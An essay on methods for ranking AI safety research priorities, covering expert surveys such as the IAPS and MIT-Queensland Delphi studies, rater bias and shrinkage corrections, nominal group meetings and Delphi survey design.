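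The survey by O'Brien and colleagues can't show whether experts with different backgrounds rate research areas differently. Of the 53 respondents, 43 answered the questions about their background. About half of these worked in academia, most of the others in industry or at nonprofits, and one in government. Machine learning or computer science was the main expertise of 84%, and public policy or governance of only 7%. The published scores are for the panel as a whole, and each area had only about five ratings, so splitting them by background would have left two or three people in each group.

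The background questions were also too coarse. Respondents could choose "Machine Learning/Artificial Intelligence" as their expertise, but no option distinguished safety specialists from other machine learning researchers, so even a thousand responses would not have shown whether the two groups rank research differently. "Industry" covered both companies that train frontier models and companies that only use them, and funders had no option of their own.

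Gekker and colleagues consulted people from industry, government and civil society for the AI Security Priorities workshop. The main tables give one combined ranking, so readers can't tell from them whether government officials and company staff would have produced different top tens.

Comparing groups takes many raters. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1 point on the five-point scale, then with ten raters per group the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.45, and only a gap of about 0.9 or more can be distinguished from chance. To detect a gap of 0.5, an organiser needs about 32 raters from each group for every area. Getting that many is feasible for a list of ten areas but not for a list of 105.

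### Specialists know most and have most at stake

O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly by inviting researchers who were first authors on the publications cited as examples of each research area. These researchers can judge their own area better than almost anyone, but their grants, students and reputation would also benefit if it ranked high.

The same overlap appears in the security exercise. Everett Smith, one of its authors, co-founded Watertight AI, a startup that sells tools for monitoring AI agents. A risk management framework for such agents ranked tenth for importance and fourth for cost-effectiveness, and the authors disclosed that recommendations of this kind could expand the company's market. This doesn't show that the ranking is wrong, and someone who monitors agents for a living has probably seen failures that others have only read about. But the disclosure statement covers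 the authors, and anyone running such an exercise should collect the same information from everyone who votes.

Research on grant review shows that it is hard to predict whether experts will rate work close to their own field more favourably or more harshly. Danielle Li found that reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health who were closer to an applicant's topic were better informed about the proposal's quality and also more favourable to it. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators were harsher on proposals near their own field. In foresight surveys about new technology, Gunther Tichy found that the top experts were over-optimistic.

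These findings may be compatible, because the reviewers had different tasks. A specialist who reads a detailed proposal can spot a weak control experiment that an outsider would miss, which lowers the score. A specialist whose topic competes with others for a shared budget has a reason to rate that topic highly. A foresight survey has no detailed proposal to criticise, so the expert's general hopes for the technology have more influence on the rating. Li also found that knowledge and favouritism can occur in the same person, so excluding that person removes both.

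A ranking of research areas looks more like a foresight survey than a review of proposals, because the experts see only a sentence or two about interpretability or data centre security, with no budget or experimental design to criticise. That suggests experts' bias about their own fields will usually raise the scores they give those fields, though nobody has tested this for AI safety research.

O'Brien and colleagues reported that in the IAPS results, every area in the category on interactions between AI agents finished in the top 30, which they took as a sign of growing concern. But five of those areas, including security between agents and detecting collusion, had only five to seven raters for each question. These were probably much the same people each time, since respondents chose whole categories. The high rankings could reflect wide concern in the field or just the enthusiasm of a few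 people who study the subject.

On the other hand, experts who chose to rate the theory of machine learning gave it low marks. "Double descent and overparameterization", which concerns why very large models can perform well on new data, averaged 2.00 for importance from three raters. Theorists may be hard on their own field, or they may believe the work is valuable for reasons that have little to do with preventing 100 deaths.

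O'Brien and colleagues could not check for own-field bias because the survey was anonymous. They hoped to reduce the problem by asking everyone to rate areas that matched their expertise, which would make the bias more uniform across areas. If every specialist added half a point to their own field, the order would hardly change. But if interpretability researchers added 0.8 and security researchers added 0.2, interpretability would gain 0.6 points over security from bias alone. The evidence above gives little reason to expect uniform bias. In the English experiment, one profession rated one treatment 1.2 points higher than the other profession did, but rated another treatment 0.3 points lower.

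### A different jury for every area

Letting experts choose what they rate causes a second problem, even if nobody is biased towards their own field. Some experts give high scores to nearly everything, and others rarely go above 3. This doesn't affect the order of the averages if every expert rates every area, but when each area has different raters, an area can rank high because its raters happened to be generous.

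Carpenter and colleagues measured this effect among doctors. After allowing for profession, age and sex, participants' general level of rating still had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale, equivalent to about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. If AI experts vary as much, the averages of two juries of three will typically differ by about 0.3 points for this reason alone. At a tractability of 4, that difference changes the promise score by 1.3 points, more than the 1.13 points that separate fifth place from tenth in the IAPS ranking.

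Having every expert rate every area would solve this, but 105 areas with two questions each means 210 judgments per expert, many of them guesses. An easier solution is to have all experts rate a few **anchor items** in addition to the areas they choose. Suppose three interpretability researchers and three security researchers each rate their own area, and all six rate the monitoring of AI agents as an anchor.

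| Raters | Average for own area | Average for the anchor | Own area after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three interpretability researchers | 4.67 | 4.67 | 4.00 |
| Three security researchers | 4.00 | 3.33 | 4.67 |

The average score for the anchor across all six is 4.00. The interpretability researchers scored it 0.67 above that and the security researchers 0.67 below, so the organiser subtracts 0.67 from the interpretability researchers' score for their own area and adds 0.67 to the security researchers' score for theirs. Security research now ranks first instead of second.

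The correction assumes that the two groups differ only in how generously they rate. If interpretability researchers actually value monitoring more than security researchers do, the correction penalises interpretability for their opinion of monitoring. Using several anchors from different parts of the field reduces this risk, since a group is less likely to favour all of them.

Anchors also don't correct own-field bias, because an expert can score the anchors fairly and still inflate the score for their own area. To measure this bias, the organiser needs **outside raters**, who understand an area but don't work in it. For an area like interpretability, these could be people who test models for dangerous capabilities and would use its results. In the questionnaire, the organiser should ask how well each rater knows the area, whether they work on it, and whether they or their employer would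 benefit from new funding. Raters can still be anonymous if the published data omit names and combine small groups.

A **rater-effects model** uses all this information at once. In words, it is

score = overall level + area effect + rater's generosity + own-field effect + chance

A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores, and the organiser ranks the areas by the area effect. Carpenter and colleagues used a model of this general type. They point out that treating one person's many ratings as independent usually makes standard errors too small. In the IAPS survey, 53 people supplied 546 assessments, about ten each, so they carry less information than assessments from 546 separate people would.

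The model works only if the juries overlap. If security researchers rate only security and interpretability researchers rate only interpretability, no calculation can separate a better area from a more generous jury. Estimating the own-field effect likewise requires some areas to be rated by both insiders and outsiders. If insiders still score an area 0.7 points higher than outsiders after the correction for generosity, the gap may reflect bias or knowledge. Showing the outsiders the insiders' written reasons and letting them score again can help show which. If the outsiders' scores rise most of the way to the insiders', the insiders probably knew something useful, although they may just have been persuasive.

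A survey the size of the IAPS one could let experts choose areas as before, then also ask each of them to rate five anchors and five areas picked at random from outside their field. This would roughly double the work for each respondent. With 53 respondents, it would yield 53 ratings for each anchor and 265 outside ratings, or about 2.5 for each of the 105 areas. Some people would answer "I don't know", but the areas that nobody chose in the actual survey would no longer depend on volunteers.

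### Pulling small juries towards the average

The top-ranked area in the IAPS survey, capability forecasting, averaged a perfect 5.00 for importance, but only three people rated it. Monitoring of AI agents averaged 4.67 from nine raters, and detecting hidden or previously unmeasured capabilities averaged 4.38 from sixteen. A perfect average is much more likely with three raters than with sixteen.

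Statisticians handle this with **shrinkage**, which moves each average towards the average for all areas, and moves it further when fewer people have rated the area:

adjusted average = (n × area's average + k × overall average) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of ratings and k sets how strongly scores are pulled toward the overall average. Setting k = 4 in effect gives every area four extra ratings at that average. The overall averages across the 76 ranked areas, calculated from the full IAPS table, are 3.86 for importance (505 ratings) and 3.55 for tractability (492 ratings).

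For capability forecasting, with three ratings for importance and four for tractability, the calculation is:

- Importance: (3 × 5.00 + 4 × 3.86) / 7 = 4.35
- Tractability: (4 × 4.25 + 4 × 3.55) / 8 = 3.90
- Promise: 4.35 × 3.90 = 17.0, down from 21.25

Repeating this for all 76 areas changes the top of the list.

| Research area | Raters (importance, tractability) | Published promise | Published place | Adjusted promise | Adjusted place |
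|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 9, 9 | 19.70 | 4 | 17.7 | 1 |
| Detecting unmeasured or latent capabilities | 16, 16 | 18.59 | 6 | 17.6 | 2 |
| Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 3, 4 | 21.25 | 1 | 17.0 | 3 |
| Evaluating deception, scheming and persuasion | 4, 4 | 20.19 | 3 | 16.8 | 4 |
| Metrics and evaluations for multiple agents | 7, 7 | 18.35 | 7 | 16.6 | 5 |
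| Evaluation methodology and metrics | 14, 15 | 17.40 | 14 | 16.6 | 6 |
| Security between multiple agents | 7, 6 | 18.29 | 8 | 16.5 | 7 |
| Evaluations of weapons-related abilities | 3, 3 | 20.22 | 2 | 16.3 | 8 |
| Cyber evaluations | 4, 4 | 19.13 | 5 | 16.3 | 9 |

Weapons evaluations fall from second to eighth and evaluation methodology climbs from fourteenth to sixth, although no expert's answers changed. The adjusted scores are also much closer together, with only 1.4 points separating the first nine, so a funder shouldn't rely much on the exact order.

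The choice of k needs a justification, because a larger k favours areas with many raters. In the standard approach, k is the variance among raters of the same area divided by the variance among the areas' true averages. O'Brien and colleagues' published variances for 15 areas range from 0.20 to 2.97, so 1 is a plausible middle value for the variance among raters. The published averages for importance have a variance of about 0.44 across areas. If the variance among raters is 1, chance accounts for about 0.19 of that, which leaves 0.25 for real differences between areas. This makes k equal to 1 divided by 0.25, or 4.

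This is a rough estimate. If the variance among raters were 0.8, k would be about 3, and if it were 1.3, k would be about 7. Throughout that range, agent monitoring and latent capabilities take the first two places, with latent capabilities moving ahead of agent monitoring once k reaches about 6. Capability forecasting stays first only if k is below about 1.5.

Shrinkage would also let the organisers keep the areas they dropped for having two or fewer ratings, since one high rating can't move an area far from the average. An area without any ratings would get 3.86 × 3.55, or 13.7, and land near the middle of the list. The organisers would have to mark it as unrated, or readers would take 13.7 for the panel's opinion.

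But shrinkage corrects for small numbers of raters, so it removes less own-field bias from areas with many raters. Suppose the raters of just two areas add half a point to their own area and everyone else scores fairly, so the overall average hardly moves. With k = 4, an area with three raters keeps about 3/7 of that bonus, or 0.2 points, while an area with sixteen raters keeps about 16/20 of it, or 0.4. The area with sixteen raters gains an advantage only because more of its members answered. An organiser who plans to use shrinkage should therefore recruit the outside raters first.

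## Collecting ideas independently and running a nominal group meeting

The people who will rate the research areas can also propose some of them, and a nominal group meeting lets them do both in about two hours if the organisers keep to one question. The group is called "nominal" because the participants sit in the same room but work alone for much of that time.

### The meeting step by step

McMillan and colleagues list published nominal groups with two to fourteen members, but the usual advice is seven at most, because larger groups run out of time. In *Quality improvement of community pharmacy services*, Newlands, Power and colleagues (2017) asked eight people in Scotland which pharmacy services most needed improving and collected 63 topics. At half a minute per topic, reading them out and writing them down would take just over half an hour. Fourteen people with as many ideas each would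 need nearly an hour before they could discuss anything.

The organisers send out one or two questions in advance. For AI safety, they might ask which research projects a funder with $10 million to spend over the next two years should start to reduce the risk of severe harm.

The meeting starts with up to twenty minutes of silent writing. Participants don't have to wait for a turn, and they write before hearing which idea a well-known colleague favours. This prevents early anchoring, in which the first suggestion makes later ones more like it. If a famous researcher opened an ordinary meeting by proposing better tests for dangerous capabilities, the others might spend the next hour listing kinds of test.

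Participants report their ideas in turn, which can take another half hour. The facilitator writes each idea on a board in the participant's own words. Anyone who thinks of something new while waiting to speak should write it down. Taking turns stops a talkative participant from using up the time and gets quiet people talking. *Documentless Assessments Using Nominal Group Interviews* (2026) quotes an observation by Delbecq and his co-authors that every member has become a participant by the second or third round.

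Next the group spends up to another half hour clarifying the ideas, so that people don't vote on items they have misread. An AI safety researcher who proposes work on "AI control" probably means keeping a model from doing damage even if it is trying to, but a government official may take it to mean regulation. Participants can also merge similar ideas if everyone agrees. With 63 topics on the board, half an hour allows less than thirty seconds for each, so a long list needs more time.

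McMillan and colleagues consider this step particularly hard for the facilitator, who has to keep the discussion going without directing it. The facilitator should remind people that they don't have to agree with an idea, because they can leave it out of their vote. Burton (1987), in *The Acute Susceptibility of Nominal Grouping to Negativity*, reports that even slight negativity can significantly influence the final vote. "What would the project produce?" is therefore a better question at this stage than "Didn't someone try that already?", which may turn people against an idea before they vote.

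In the private vote, which takes about ten minutes, each participant gives five points to their first choice, down to one point for their fifth. Everyone knows who proposed each idea, but the ballots are confidential, so a junior researcher can leave out a senior colleague's idea without offending anyone. The interviewers in *Documentless Assessments Using Nominal Group Interviews* instead had everyone turn over a voting card at the same moment. That also prevents copying, but it reveals how each person voted, which could be awkward among people who fund or employ one another.

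The group then discusses the totals, and some organisers let people vote again.

The vote produces a shortlist rather than a full ranking. Seven people with five picks each can choose at most 35 ideas, so if there are 63 on the board, at least 28 get no points. An idea that one person ranks first and nobody else picks gets five points, the same as an idea that five people rank fifth, so organisers should publish the number of people who picked each idea next to its points.

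### Two health exercises

Gusmão, Abraão and colleagues (2024) used the technique to set priorities for research on the role of Brazilian nurses in preventing the overuse of antibiotics (*Research priorities for antimicrobial stewardship nurses in a middle-income country*). They invited 69 nurses to an online workshop, and 26 came. The nurses submitted 68 ideas through a web form, and three small groups turned these into 45 research questions. Each group chose its top three, and the whole workshop voted on the resulting nine.

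Many participants had trouble with the clarification step. They had submitted themes, such as "Nursing training needed", and the facilitators had to help them turn these into questions that a study could answer. An AI safety panel would probably have the same trouble with an entry like "more interpretability".

In the final vote, each person could choose only one question. The winner, about nurses' competences in managing antimicrobials, got 8 of the 30 votes (the facilitators could vote too). Five of the other finalists were about what nurses and students know or how to teach them, and together these got 9 votes. If the groups had merged those five questions, and their supporters had stayed with the merged one, it would have won. Votes split in the same way when organisers divide interpretability into several items.

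The Scottish exercise gives some idea of how much a small group misses. The eight participants combined their 63 topics into 20, which Newlands and colleagues then sent to a larger panel as the start of a Delphi survey. The panel added eight topics, but only one met the consensus criterion in the next round, and it duplicated a topic already on the list. So the eight participants seem to have found everything the larger panel considered most important. However, the panel had seen their list before adding to it, and might have valued other topics if it had started without one.

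### Why participants write before they talk

In 1974, Van de Ven and Delbecq compared their nominal group technique with a Delphi survey and ordinary discussion groups by asking people to write a job description for student dormitory counsellors. The nominal and Delphi groups produced many more ideas than the discussion groups, and members of the nominal groups were the most satisfied. Van de Ven and Delbecq had a stake in the result because they designed one of the methods, but psychologists without that stake have also found that people produce more ideas when they work alone.

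Those psychologists use "nominal group" a little differently, to mean several people who work alone and never meet, and whose ideas the researchers pool after removing duplicates. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments that compared pooled individuals with groups who brainstormed aloud. The pooled individuals produced more ideas in 18 of them. There was no difference in the other four, all of which used pairs.

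Diehl and Stroebe wanted to know why. People in a group might make less effort because nobody can see who contributed what, hold back ideas for fear of looking foolish, or lose ideas because only one person can speak at a time. To test the last explanation, Diehl and Stroebe gave 60 psychology students, in groups of four, 15 minutes to suggest ways of reducing unemployment in Germany. Some sat in separate rooms with lights that showed when another member was speaking, and had to stay silent until the lights went off.

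| Condition | Average number of different ideas per four people |
|---|---|
| Together in one room | 56 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for a turn, hearing the others | 38 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for a turn, not hearing the others | 46 |
| Separate rooms, free to speak at any time | 103 |
| Each person working alone | 106 |

Students who had to wait produced at most about half as many ideas as those who didn't, even when they couldn't hear what the others were saying. This counts against the theories that other people's ideas distract us and that we fear their reactions. Time wasn't too short either, since the groups who sat together talked for only 73% of the session. With only three groups in each condition, the averages are rough, but the difference between waiting and not waiting was far too large to attribute to chance.

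Diehl and Stroebe suggested that people who have to remember an idea until they can speak are less able to think of the next one. In *Production blocking and idea generation*, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx later tested the effect of such delays on people working alone at computers, and found that long waits disrupted their trains of thought. If having to remember ideas is what causes the problem, writing them down solves most of it. Participants in a nominal group still have to wait to report their ideas, but they have already written them down.

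Fear of judgment also matters in some settings. In another of Diehl and Stroebe's experiments, students who worked alone produced about 47 ideas per topic, while students who believed that judges were listening, or that psychology classes would watch a recording, produced about 26. Such fear explained little of the difference between individuals and groups in these experiments, whose participants were pupils and students told not to criticise each other. It may matter more on an AI safety panel, where participants may sit across from someone who reviews their grant applications.

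For a funder who can support only three projects, the quality of the ideas matters as well as the number. In an experiment with 48 school pupils, Diehl and Stroebe also had an assistant rate each idea for originality and feasibility. On average, four pupils working separately produced 75 ideas, 9.5 of them good, while groups of four produced 28, 2.5 of them good. The average quality was about the same, so the pupils who worked alone had more good ideas mainly because they had more ideas overall.

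In *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (2010), Karan Girotra, Christian Terwiesch and Karl Ulrich compared groups that worked together throughout with groups whose members first worked alone and then together. They looked at the best ideas instead of the average. The groups that started alone produced more and better ideas and were better at recognising which of their ideas were good. Building on other people's suggestions, which is standard brainstorming advice, did not increase the number or quality of ideas.

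### More ideas do not guarantee a better ranking

Most of these experiments measured how many ideas people had, not how well they ranked them. *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups*, a review of three decades of research, describes a first phase in which psychologists compared groups by the number of ideas they produced. The experiments are therefore good evidence about collecting ideas but weak evidence about ranking them.

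Suppose that one idea in a hundred is excellent. A list of 56 ideas, the average for the students who brainstormed together, has a 43% chance of containing at least one excellent idea. A list of 106, the average for those who worked alone, has a 66% chance. But if voters pick out an excellent idea from the longer list only half the time, the chance that one ends up at the top falls to about 33%. The shorter list would then be better if voters could reliably pick out the best idea on it.

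Girotra and colleagues measured how well groups selected ideas, which was possible because the task was to invent consumer products and outside raters could judge which ones people would want to buy. Nobody can check a ranking of AI safety research that way. There is therefore good experimental support for collecting ideas through silent writing, but the argument for ranking them in the same meeting depends more on fairness, since everyone gets a turn and a private ballot.

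### Information that stays hidden

Private voting can miss the best option when each expert knows only some of its advantages, because that option can then look worse than another to every expert. Psychologists call this situation a **hidden profile**.

For example, suppose three experts have to choose between funding research on monitoring AI agents and research on data centre security. All three know the same three arguments for monitoring. There are six equally strong arguments for security research, but they are split among the experts, so each knows only two. Each expert sees three arguments for monitoring and two for security, so monitoring wins unanimously in a private vote. If they had shared everything they knew, security would have won by six arguments to three.

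No rule for combining the scores can correct this, because all three ballots favour monitoring. The experts have to share what they know by talking, but this often fails too. In a 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus, groups of four students chose among candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, most groups picked the best candidate. When the researchers divided the information about his strengths among the members, an arrangement called a hidden profile, most groups picked someone else, even though together they had all the information they needed. They spent too much of the discussion on what everyone already knew. A 2012 review of 65 hidden-profile studies by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups with full information.

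AI safety panels probably have many hidden profiles. Company staff know about unpublished failures of their models, officials know about classified threats, and academics know which published results they could not replicate. Some panelists aren't allowed to share what they know with the others.

The standard nominal group meeting does little to bring out knowledge that only some people in the group have, because participants report their ideas without reasons and then discuss mainly what the ideas mean. An organiser could add a short round before the vote in which each person silently writes down one fact about a leading idea that the others may not know. The facilitator then collects these facts from each person in turn. Writing silently matters here too, because the first person to speak may turn the discussion back to what everyone knows.

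### The AI Security Priorities workshop

The closest published AI example is the AI Security Priorities workshop. Gekker and colleagues first invited 30 senior experts to scoping interviews, and five accepted. Two worked in government, one in industry and two at nonprofits. Each interview lasted about an hour. The researchers took notes but did not record the interviews, and two of the researchers identified recurring themes, which informed a starting list of 60 possible projects.

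Fourteen people then attended the workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. Eight were experts in cybersecurity and AI, three in AI policy and national security, and three in both. Before the event, they received background reading, the project list and instructions for scoring. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The organisers divided them into small groups that mixed sectors and expertise, each with a trained facilitator and a note-taker.

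| Step | Standard nominal group | AI Security Priorities workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | One or two questions | A list of 60 projects, sent in advance |
| New ideas | Silent writing | Structured brainstorming, with no mention of silence |
| Reporting | One idea per person in turn | No fixed order mentioned |
| Merging | By the participants, if all agree | By the researchers |
| Clarification | Before the vote | No separate step before the rating |
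| Judgment | Private ranking of about five favourites | Independent rating of every project for importance |
| Afterwards | Discussion, sometimes a second vote | Discussion in small groups, with no second rating reported |

The biggest difference is that the organisers' list came first. McMillan and colleagues describe starting from a literature review or a survey as a known variation of the technique, so this was acceptable. A prepared list also saves time and helps participants see how specific an idea should be. But it can anchor them before they think of their own ideas. The list only grew from 60 projects to 68 after brainstorming and merging. Perhaps the first list was nearly complete, or people who had just read 60 projects found it hard to think of a different kind. An organiser could test this by asking half of the participants to write down their own ideas before seeing the prepared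 list.

The workshop followed the nominal group method more closely in the scoring. Participants rated the projects independently before discussing their reasons, so nobody could adjust a score to match a senior colleague's. They could rate every project, though they were allowed to skip some. This largely avoids the problem in the IAPS survey, where each research area had a different set of raters.

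Rating before discussion also has a drawback, because a participant who had misread a project might have learned of the mistake only after scoring it. Suppose thirteen people rate a project 4 and one person, who has misunderstood it, rates it 1. The average is 3.79 instead of 4.00, which may be enough to move the project several places in the ranking. If a government participant told the others about a threat they hadn't known of, that information could no longer affect the scores. A second private rating after the discussion would have let people correct their answers, and the organisers could have published both sets of ratings.

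Seven additional experts later estimated how much effort each project would take. They had a better chance of avoiding such mistakes because they scored the projects in individual video calls, could ask a facilitator what a term meant, and could revise their ratings before submitting them. The researchers then rescaled the importance scores and combined them with effort and neglectedness to calculate cost-effectiveness.

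### Commercial interests and the review

Whoever writes the starting list and merges the new ideas has a lot of influence over the result, even if someone else does the voting. At the workshop, some of that influence belonged to Irregular, a company with a financial interest. Its researchers helped design the workshop, worked with RAND's to conduct the interviews that informed the list, and reviewed the chapters that experts wrote about the winning projects. Two of the authors, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, co-founded Irregular and own equity in it.

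Gekker and colleagues disclose that four of the recommendations match services Irregular sells. Specifications for elite red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, ranked second on cost-effectiveness, and AI security standards ranked seventh. Public-private partnerships ranked sixth on importance, and protocols for auditing AI companies ranked seventh. The 14 participants gave the importance scores, but a reader can't tell how they would have scored a list someone else had written.

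RAND had independent reviewers look for bias and judge whether the evidence supported the recommendations. The reviewers received the disclosure statement before they started. They had to disclose their own relationships, and none had a financial interest in organisations that the recommendations could affect.

Such a review can catch a loaded question or a recommendation that goes beyond the scores. It is worse at catching omissions, since a reviewer who reads a list of 68 projects doesn't see the ones nobody wrote down. Organisers with a commercial interest could reduce this problem by asking someone without one to write the starting list and do the merging. They could also publish where each item came from and which items they merged. Publishing this would take little work, and readers could check it for themselves.

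### A nominal group for AI safety research

The workshop covered only AI security, and many of its projects concerned policy or coordination. Nobody seems to have published a nominal group study of AI safety research areas as a whole, and searches of preprint servers, PubMed and the web found none. O'Brien and colleagues used questionnaires, as did Saeri and colleagues. For *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the organisers combined proposals from the International AI Safety Report and about a dozen other documents, and more than 100 conference participants discussed the result. In *Cyber-Creativity*, 31 members of an AI task force used a method inspired by the nominal group technique, but they were identifying research challenges in human-AI creativity.

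A nominal group study of AI safety research would not need a large budget. An organiser could recruit 28 experts and divide them into four groups of seven, one each for company researchers, academics, government staff and funders. The organiser could then see which ideas occur to only one kind of expert. There is much stronger reason to include a project on the final list if all four groups propose it without seeing a list than if the organisers suggested it.

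The four groups would then have to agree on a common ranking. McMillan and colleagues describe a pharmacy study in which participants did this in a second meeting. The participants ranked the combined results individually, discussed them in new groups that mixed people from different backgrounds, and ranked them again. Each meeting took half a day.

*Methodological reflections to support good practice in using nominal group techniques* recommends a pilot meeting to test the questions and the procedure. If no significant changes are needed, the pilot can count as one of the real meetings, provided the organisers planned for this and obtained the participants' consent. The organisers should also state their consensus criterion in writing before the first group meets. For this design, they might require that an item appear in the top ten of at least three of the four groups.

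## Running a Delphi survey: rounds, feedback and when to stop

A Delphi survey can include hundreds of people in different countries, while a nominal group has to fit around a table on the same day. But the survey is much slower, and Shang estimates that even two rounds take two to six months.

In a classic Delphi, the organisers ask open questions in the first round and turn the answers into a list of items. In the second round, the experts score the items and give their reasons. In the third, they see the group's answers and can revise their scores. Organisers who already have a list can start with the scoring.

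The experts are anonymous to one another but usually not to the organisers, who need to know who gave which answers to return them and send reminders. Written comments are harder to keep anonymous than scores. In a field as small as AI safety, a remark about an unpublished test at a particular company might have only three possible authors, so the organisers should remove such details before sharing the comments.

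### An open first round: the 2020 AI forecasting Delphi

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) used a Delphi survey to set an agenda for research on predicting how AI will develop. The panel rated research questions rather than risks, about five years before the IAPS survey did something similar for AI safety.

In one survey, 32 experts received four open questions by email, including which questions forecasting researchers should prioritise and which methods they should use. Six answered at first, and nine more after a reminder. Four facilitators then merged duplicates and grouped the research questions by topic, starting with the topics that seemed to interest the panel most. The experts later scored the questions in that order, which gave them a hint of what their colleagues cared about. Shuffling the topics for each expert would have avoided this.

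Before the scoring, the experts could discuss the list anonymously in a shared document, but they made only two minor comments. Twelve of the fifteen then rated the items for importance and feasibility from 1 to 5. The question of how best to validate forecasts of AI progress ranked first for importance, with an average of 4.62 from eight raters, and scored 3.84 for feasibility.

The study ended there, so nobody could change a score after seeing the others' scores. This makes its ratings closer to those of a one-off survey. A second rating round might have helped with the feasibility of "statistical forecasting techniques", which only two experts rated. The average was 3 and the standard deviation 2.83, so one expert must have answered 1 and the other 5, and the published average matches neither opinion. They may have had different techniques in mind, which they would have discovered by reading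 each other's reasons.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues accepted partial answers to keep people from dropping out. They list the many missing scores as a major limitation, since they couldn't know why an expert had skipped an item.

### The MIT-Queensland Delphi

Saeri and colleagues ran a far bigger survey in late 2025, with 272 experts from 37 countries. They skipped the open round and used an existing list of 24 AI risks.

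The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they forecast the severity of harm over five years in two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and in "pragmatic mitigations" they take cost-effective ones. The experts also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 industries were to the risk, and how responsible each kind of actor was for dealing with it. Each risk therefore required 28 ratings and two forecasts. The average expert claimed expertise in about eight risks, so answering every question took about 224 ratings and 16 forecasts.

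Round one, in September, collected first ratings and optional reasons. In round two, in October, the experts saw histograms of the panel's ratings and anonymous comments, and could revise their answers. Round three, in November, repeated this with the October results. A summary written by a language model appeared above the comments, and the form already contained each expert's earlier answers to save work. The published example of feedback on the severity forecasts comes from round three, so experts may have had only one chance to revise those forecasts.

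Some experts used the comments to argue with each other. One thought that others had underestimated how often users deliberately provoke toxic content from AI systems. Another was surprised that so few people saw arts and entertainment as highly vulnerable to toxic content, and linked to a news report about a company's chatbot guidelines. The shared document in the 2020 study contained no arguments like these. The bigger panel probably helped, as did letting people comment on a specific rating while they were giving it.

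These are the five risks with the highest expected severity under business as usual, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8 |
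| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1 |

Only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth, so the order of the top five means very little. Pragmatic mitigations lowered the expected severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics (companies or states racing to release AI systems) fell from 16.6% to 7%. Five risks stayed above 10%, including environmental harm, which had the fewest raters.

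MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for the general public, gives as its first takeaway that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. Saeri and colleagues call 10% a reference level for comparing risks and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk above or below that level.

Saeri and colleagues got a different order when they also asked all the experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks led with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI systems came eighth, though it was twentieth for severity. Both the question and the group answering it had changed, since everyone answered this one, including people who had not rated the severity of overreliance because they didn't consider themselves experts on it.

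The experts judged AI users and the affected public most vulnerable to nearly all the risks. They gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable industries.

### What counted as consensus

In their methods section, Saeri and colleagues set two conditions for consensus on vulnerability and responsibility. At least 90% of the ratings had to lie within one point of the median, and more than 60% had to be exactly on it. However, the supplement gives the second figure as 50%, and the charts mark items based on the 90% condition alone.

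The difference changes whether some items count as consensus. Suppose 100 experts rate how responsible developers are for a risk, and 20 answer 5, 55 answer 4, 17 answer 3 and 8 answer 2. The median is 4, and 92 ratings are within one point of it, but only 55 are equal to it. The item counts as consensus in the charts and under the supplement's rule, but not under the rule in the methods section.

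Saeri and colleagues report that experts agreed more at the ends of the scale. They reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median vulnerability of 5, but on only 14% of those with a median of 3. The second condition makes some difference like this likely, because a median of 5 requires about half the panel to choose 5, while a median of 3 can come from 35 people answering 2, 30 answering 3 and 35 answering 4. The 90% condition instead makes consensus easier at a median of 3, because it allows three different answers there but only two around a median of 5. If the percentages use only the 90% condition, as the charts do, the agreement at the top of the scale is more impressive than it looks.

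They applied no consensus rule to the severity forecasts, since each expert had given a spread of probabilities instead of a single number.

### Why pre-filled answers look stable

Each expert had more than 200 ratings to give, so it was reasonable to fill in their earlier answers for them. Otherwise many more might have given up. But the responses don't show whether an expert who kept a 4 reconsidered it or scrolled past it.

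Suppose 40 out of 100 experts would change a rating if they read the others' reasons. If the form is blank and requires a new answer, the organisers would see 40 changes. If the form is pre-filled with the previous ratings and only a quarter of the experts reread the item, the organisers would see about 10 changes, and could easily conclude that the other 90 experts had considered the arguments and kept their ratings.

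On an empty form, by contrast, people who can't remember what they answered a month ago may put 3 instead of 4 for no reason, which looks like a change of mind. A better form would show the earlier answer next to an empty box and ask the expert to click "keep" or "change". In a long survey, the organisers could require this only for the items on which the panel is most divided. They could also give a random half of the panel the pre-filled form to measure how much difference it makes.

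The main text of the MIT-Queensland paper gives the final ratings but not how far they moved between rounds. The authors have published their data, so if the files include the earlier rounds, someone could count the changes. A low count would be hard to interpret, because the pre-filled form made keeping a rating easier than changing it. But pre-filling also protects against conformity, since joining the majority takes more effort.

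### Drop-out and false agreement

Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. Shang reports that drop-out in classic Delphi surveys ranges from 0% to 92%, so 79% is a good result for such a long questionnaire.

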